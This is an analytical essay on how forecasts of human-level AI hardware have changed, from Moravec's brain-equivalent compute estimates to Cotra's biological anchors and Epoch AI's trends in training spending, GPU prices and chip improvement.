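In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that since the 1970s his estimate of the computing power required had risen a hundredfold, while the price he thought people would pay had fallen from billions of dollars to $1,000.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
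|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme, for a few billion dollars | About 10 years later |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

He gave up the first two dates when nobody paid for the huge project they depended on. The later dates, which depended only on the falling price of computing, moved much less.

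Moravec published his next revision in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), though it is often dated to 2009, when the article went online. He wrote that a typical PC was 10,000 times too weak and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which means 2028 to 2038. Grace read this as a delay, apparently because costs were falling more slowly.

However, the article updated *Rise of the Robots*, from 1999, in which Moravec already expected the gap to close in 30 to 40 years, between 2029 and 2039. The end date had hardly changed in nine years. The sentence about falling costs that Grace quoted was also in the 1999 version, and Moravec seems to have been making a different point, that robotics laboratories had stopped moving to ever cheaper machines, so each machine finally became more powerful.

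Moravec's forecasts in those years were not entirely consistent. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he estimated that the same millionfold gap would take "two or three decades" to close, which brings the date back to the 2020s. A million is about 20 doublings, so closing the gap in 20 years requires a doubling every year, while closing it in 40 years requires one every two years.

Judging by two laptops in the articles, a slower pace than yearly doubling was more realistic. A 1999 Apple iBook cost $1,600 and ran at a little over 500 MIPS, and a 2008 MacBook cost $1,099 and ran at about 10,000. Speed per dollar rose 29-fold in those nine years, or about 45% a year, whereas yearly doubling would have raised it 512-fold. If the 45% rate continued from 2008, a $1,000 computer would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2033, in the middle of Moravec's revised range.

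Both articles also predicted that by 2010 robots the size of people would do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the garbage. In 1999 he thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough to guide a mobile robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings. By 2008 ordinary PCs were ten times that fast, and he had raised the requirement to 10,000 MIPS. Hardware had met the first target on time but was not enough, so the date when hardware reaches a target speed may not be the date when capable robots arrive.

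### The first capable machine and the cheap one

Moravec set a price limit of $1,000 because he believed nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. Grace doubted this. A computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker day and night for three years earns about $1.3 million, so Grace expected somebody to build human-level AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every four years, as Grace then estimated, raising the price limit a thousandfold brings the date forward by 12 years. If computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, it brings the date forward by 17 years. A specialised chip that ran a thousand times faster would save about as much time, minus the time needed to design it.

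Buyers have gone far beyond either limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Weighted by bits, one H100 does about five times as many operations per second as Moravec estimated for the human brain, so by his estimate the site has enough computing power for about 7.5 million brains. Highly capable language models appeared in data centres like this one well before anyone could run them on a $1,000 machine.

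Moravec got the economics wrong because a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, rather than getting just one artificial worker for its money. He described this arrangement for robots in the same paper. Large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would process the training data, and the maker would copy the finished programs into many cheap machines. If he had applied that idea to his $20 million supercomputer, he could have divided its cost among all the copies.

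Still, he was right for a long time. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that did over 10 trillion operations per second for about $6 million. At that price, 100 trillion operations per second would have cost about $60 million. A large company could have paid that, but none knew how to turn the hardware into a useful AI. Large budgets came only after smaller experiments had shown that bigger models worked better.

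Cheap machines soon matched expensive ones, at least for language. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models running on a single top gaming GPU, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models tend to tune them for the tests. Faster chips explain little of this progress, since computing power per dollar grows only 49% a year. Most of it came from smaller models that do more with the same hardware.

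Since then, gaming GPUs have become much more expensive. Connor (2026), in *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average*, reported in September that the RTX 5090 cost 136% more than its list price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which compares the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found that prices rose by 35% in three months. The date-shift formula also applies to price rises. If chips improve by 49% a year, a 35% rise sets buyers back nine months, and the doubling of the RTX 5080's price sets them back 21 months. Cheap machines can therefore arrive a year or two later than forecast even if chips improve on schedule.

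Robot makers also need chips that use little power. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor T3000 & T2000 Unveiled For Physical AI*, reports that Nvidia's planned T2000 module will perform 400 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 40 watts. If 4-bit operations count as instructions, a robot will soon be able to carry more computing power than Moravec's 100 million MIPS. However, the module has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold only a fairly small model.

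### How later forecasts treat hardware

Later forecasters tried to predict when somebody could afford to train a capable model, rather than when a $1,000 machine would match the brain. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used several comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then estimated when the largest project could buy that much computation.

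In her main forecast, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double about every two years from roughly $1 billion in 2025 until it reached a limit. The forecast's median date was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own estimate to about 2040. The model had no separate term for specialised chips, so the price trend included any gain from them.

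When spending and algorithms improve as well as chips, a specialised chip saves less time. The gain becomes

(ln S − rD) / g years

where r is still the rate at which rival chips improve, and g is the combined growth rate of everything that brings the threshold closer. In Cotra's model, r is 0.28 and g is about 0.90. In Epoch AI's current figures, the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year, so g is ln 5, or 1.61, even without better algorithms.

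| What the forecast is about | r | g | Tenfold gain at once | Tenfold gain after 5 years of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap machine, with chips improving by 49% a year | 0.40 | 0.40 | 5.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Cotra's 2020 model | 0.28 | 0.90 | 2.6 years | 1.0 year |
| The largest training runs at today's pace | 0.40 | 1.61 | 1.4 years | 0.2 years |

Even a very good specialised chip changes the expected date of the first capable machine by little more than a year, because companies can also buy more chips. Epoch AI's figures suggest that companies have increased computation mostly by buying more. Training costs rise 3.5-fold each year, which accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in computation on a logarithmic scale.

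That growth in spending cannot last long, since five more years of it would multiply the cost of a training run by 525. Once budgets stop growing, growth in computation has to come from better chips, and g falls towards 0.40. The same tenfold gain is then worth nearly six years instead of 1.4. A shortage of electricity could have a similar effect sooner, because a company that is short of power, as OpenAI is, can increase its computation only by using more efficient chips.

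Forecasts also depend on which GPUs the forecaster follows. At Epoch AI's latest rate for AI chips, a tenfold improvement takes 5.8 years. In the older study, Epoch AI found doubling times of 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the top GPUs of each date, which means a tenfold improvement takes 6.9 and 9.8 years respectively. The fastest and slowest of these trends differ by four years. That is more than the time gained by a chip planned to be ten times better, assuming OpenAI's 29-month schedule and a trend of 48% improvement a year.

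### Feedback from AI to the supply of chips

All these calculations assume that chips improve at a steady rate, but AI could speed up that improvement. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguished three ways in which AI could help to produce better AI, each with its own delay.

| What AI improves | What causes the delay | Forethought's delay | Effect on the date-shift formula |
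|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Testing new methods and training new models | The shortest, since existing chips can run the new software | The capable machine needs less computing power |
| Chip technology | Making the new chips | Months | Designs take less time, and chips improve faster |
| Chip production | Building factories and their equipment | Years | More chips, which may also become cheaper |

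Forethought expects the software feedback loop to start first and run fastest because software doesn't have to be manufactured. If software improvements run out, better chips and then more factories could keep progress accelerating, but each round of improvement would take longer.

In OpenAI's schedule for its Jalapeño chip, 16 of the 29 months came before tape-out. If AI reduced those 16 months to nothing, a later chip of the same kind would still take 13 months. Faster chip design could therefore bring forward the arrival of a cheap machine by at most 16 months, and only once, because there would be no design time left to cut.

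A lasting rise in the rate of improvement would matter more. Suppose a machine needs chips with ten times today's performance per dollar. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year (a continuous growth rate, r, of 0.40), those chips arrive in 5.8 years. If AI doubles r to 0.80, but the first improved chips reach customers only after two years, they arrive in 3.9 years. With a four-year delay, they arrive in 4.9 years. The extra two years of delay roughly halve the time saved, from 1.9 years to 0.9.

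More factories could end the shortage that keeps chip prices high, though they would not make any one chip faster. If abundant supply cut the price of Nvidia's GB200 from around $37,000 per GPU to twice its manufacturing cost of roughly $6,400, a dollar would buy 2.9 times as much computing power, the same gain as 2.7 years of improvement at 49% a year. But someone would have to build the factories and then the data centres to house the chips. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre alone takes about two years to build.
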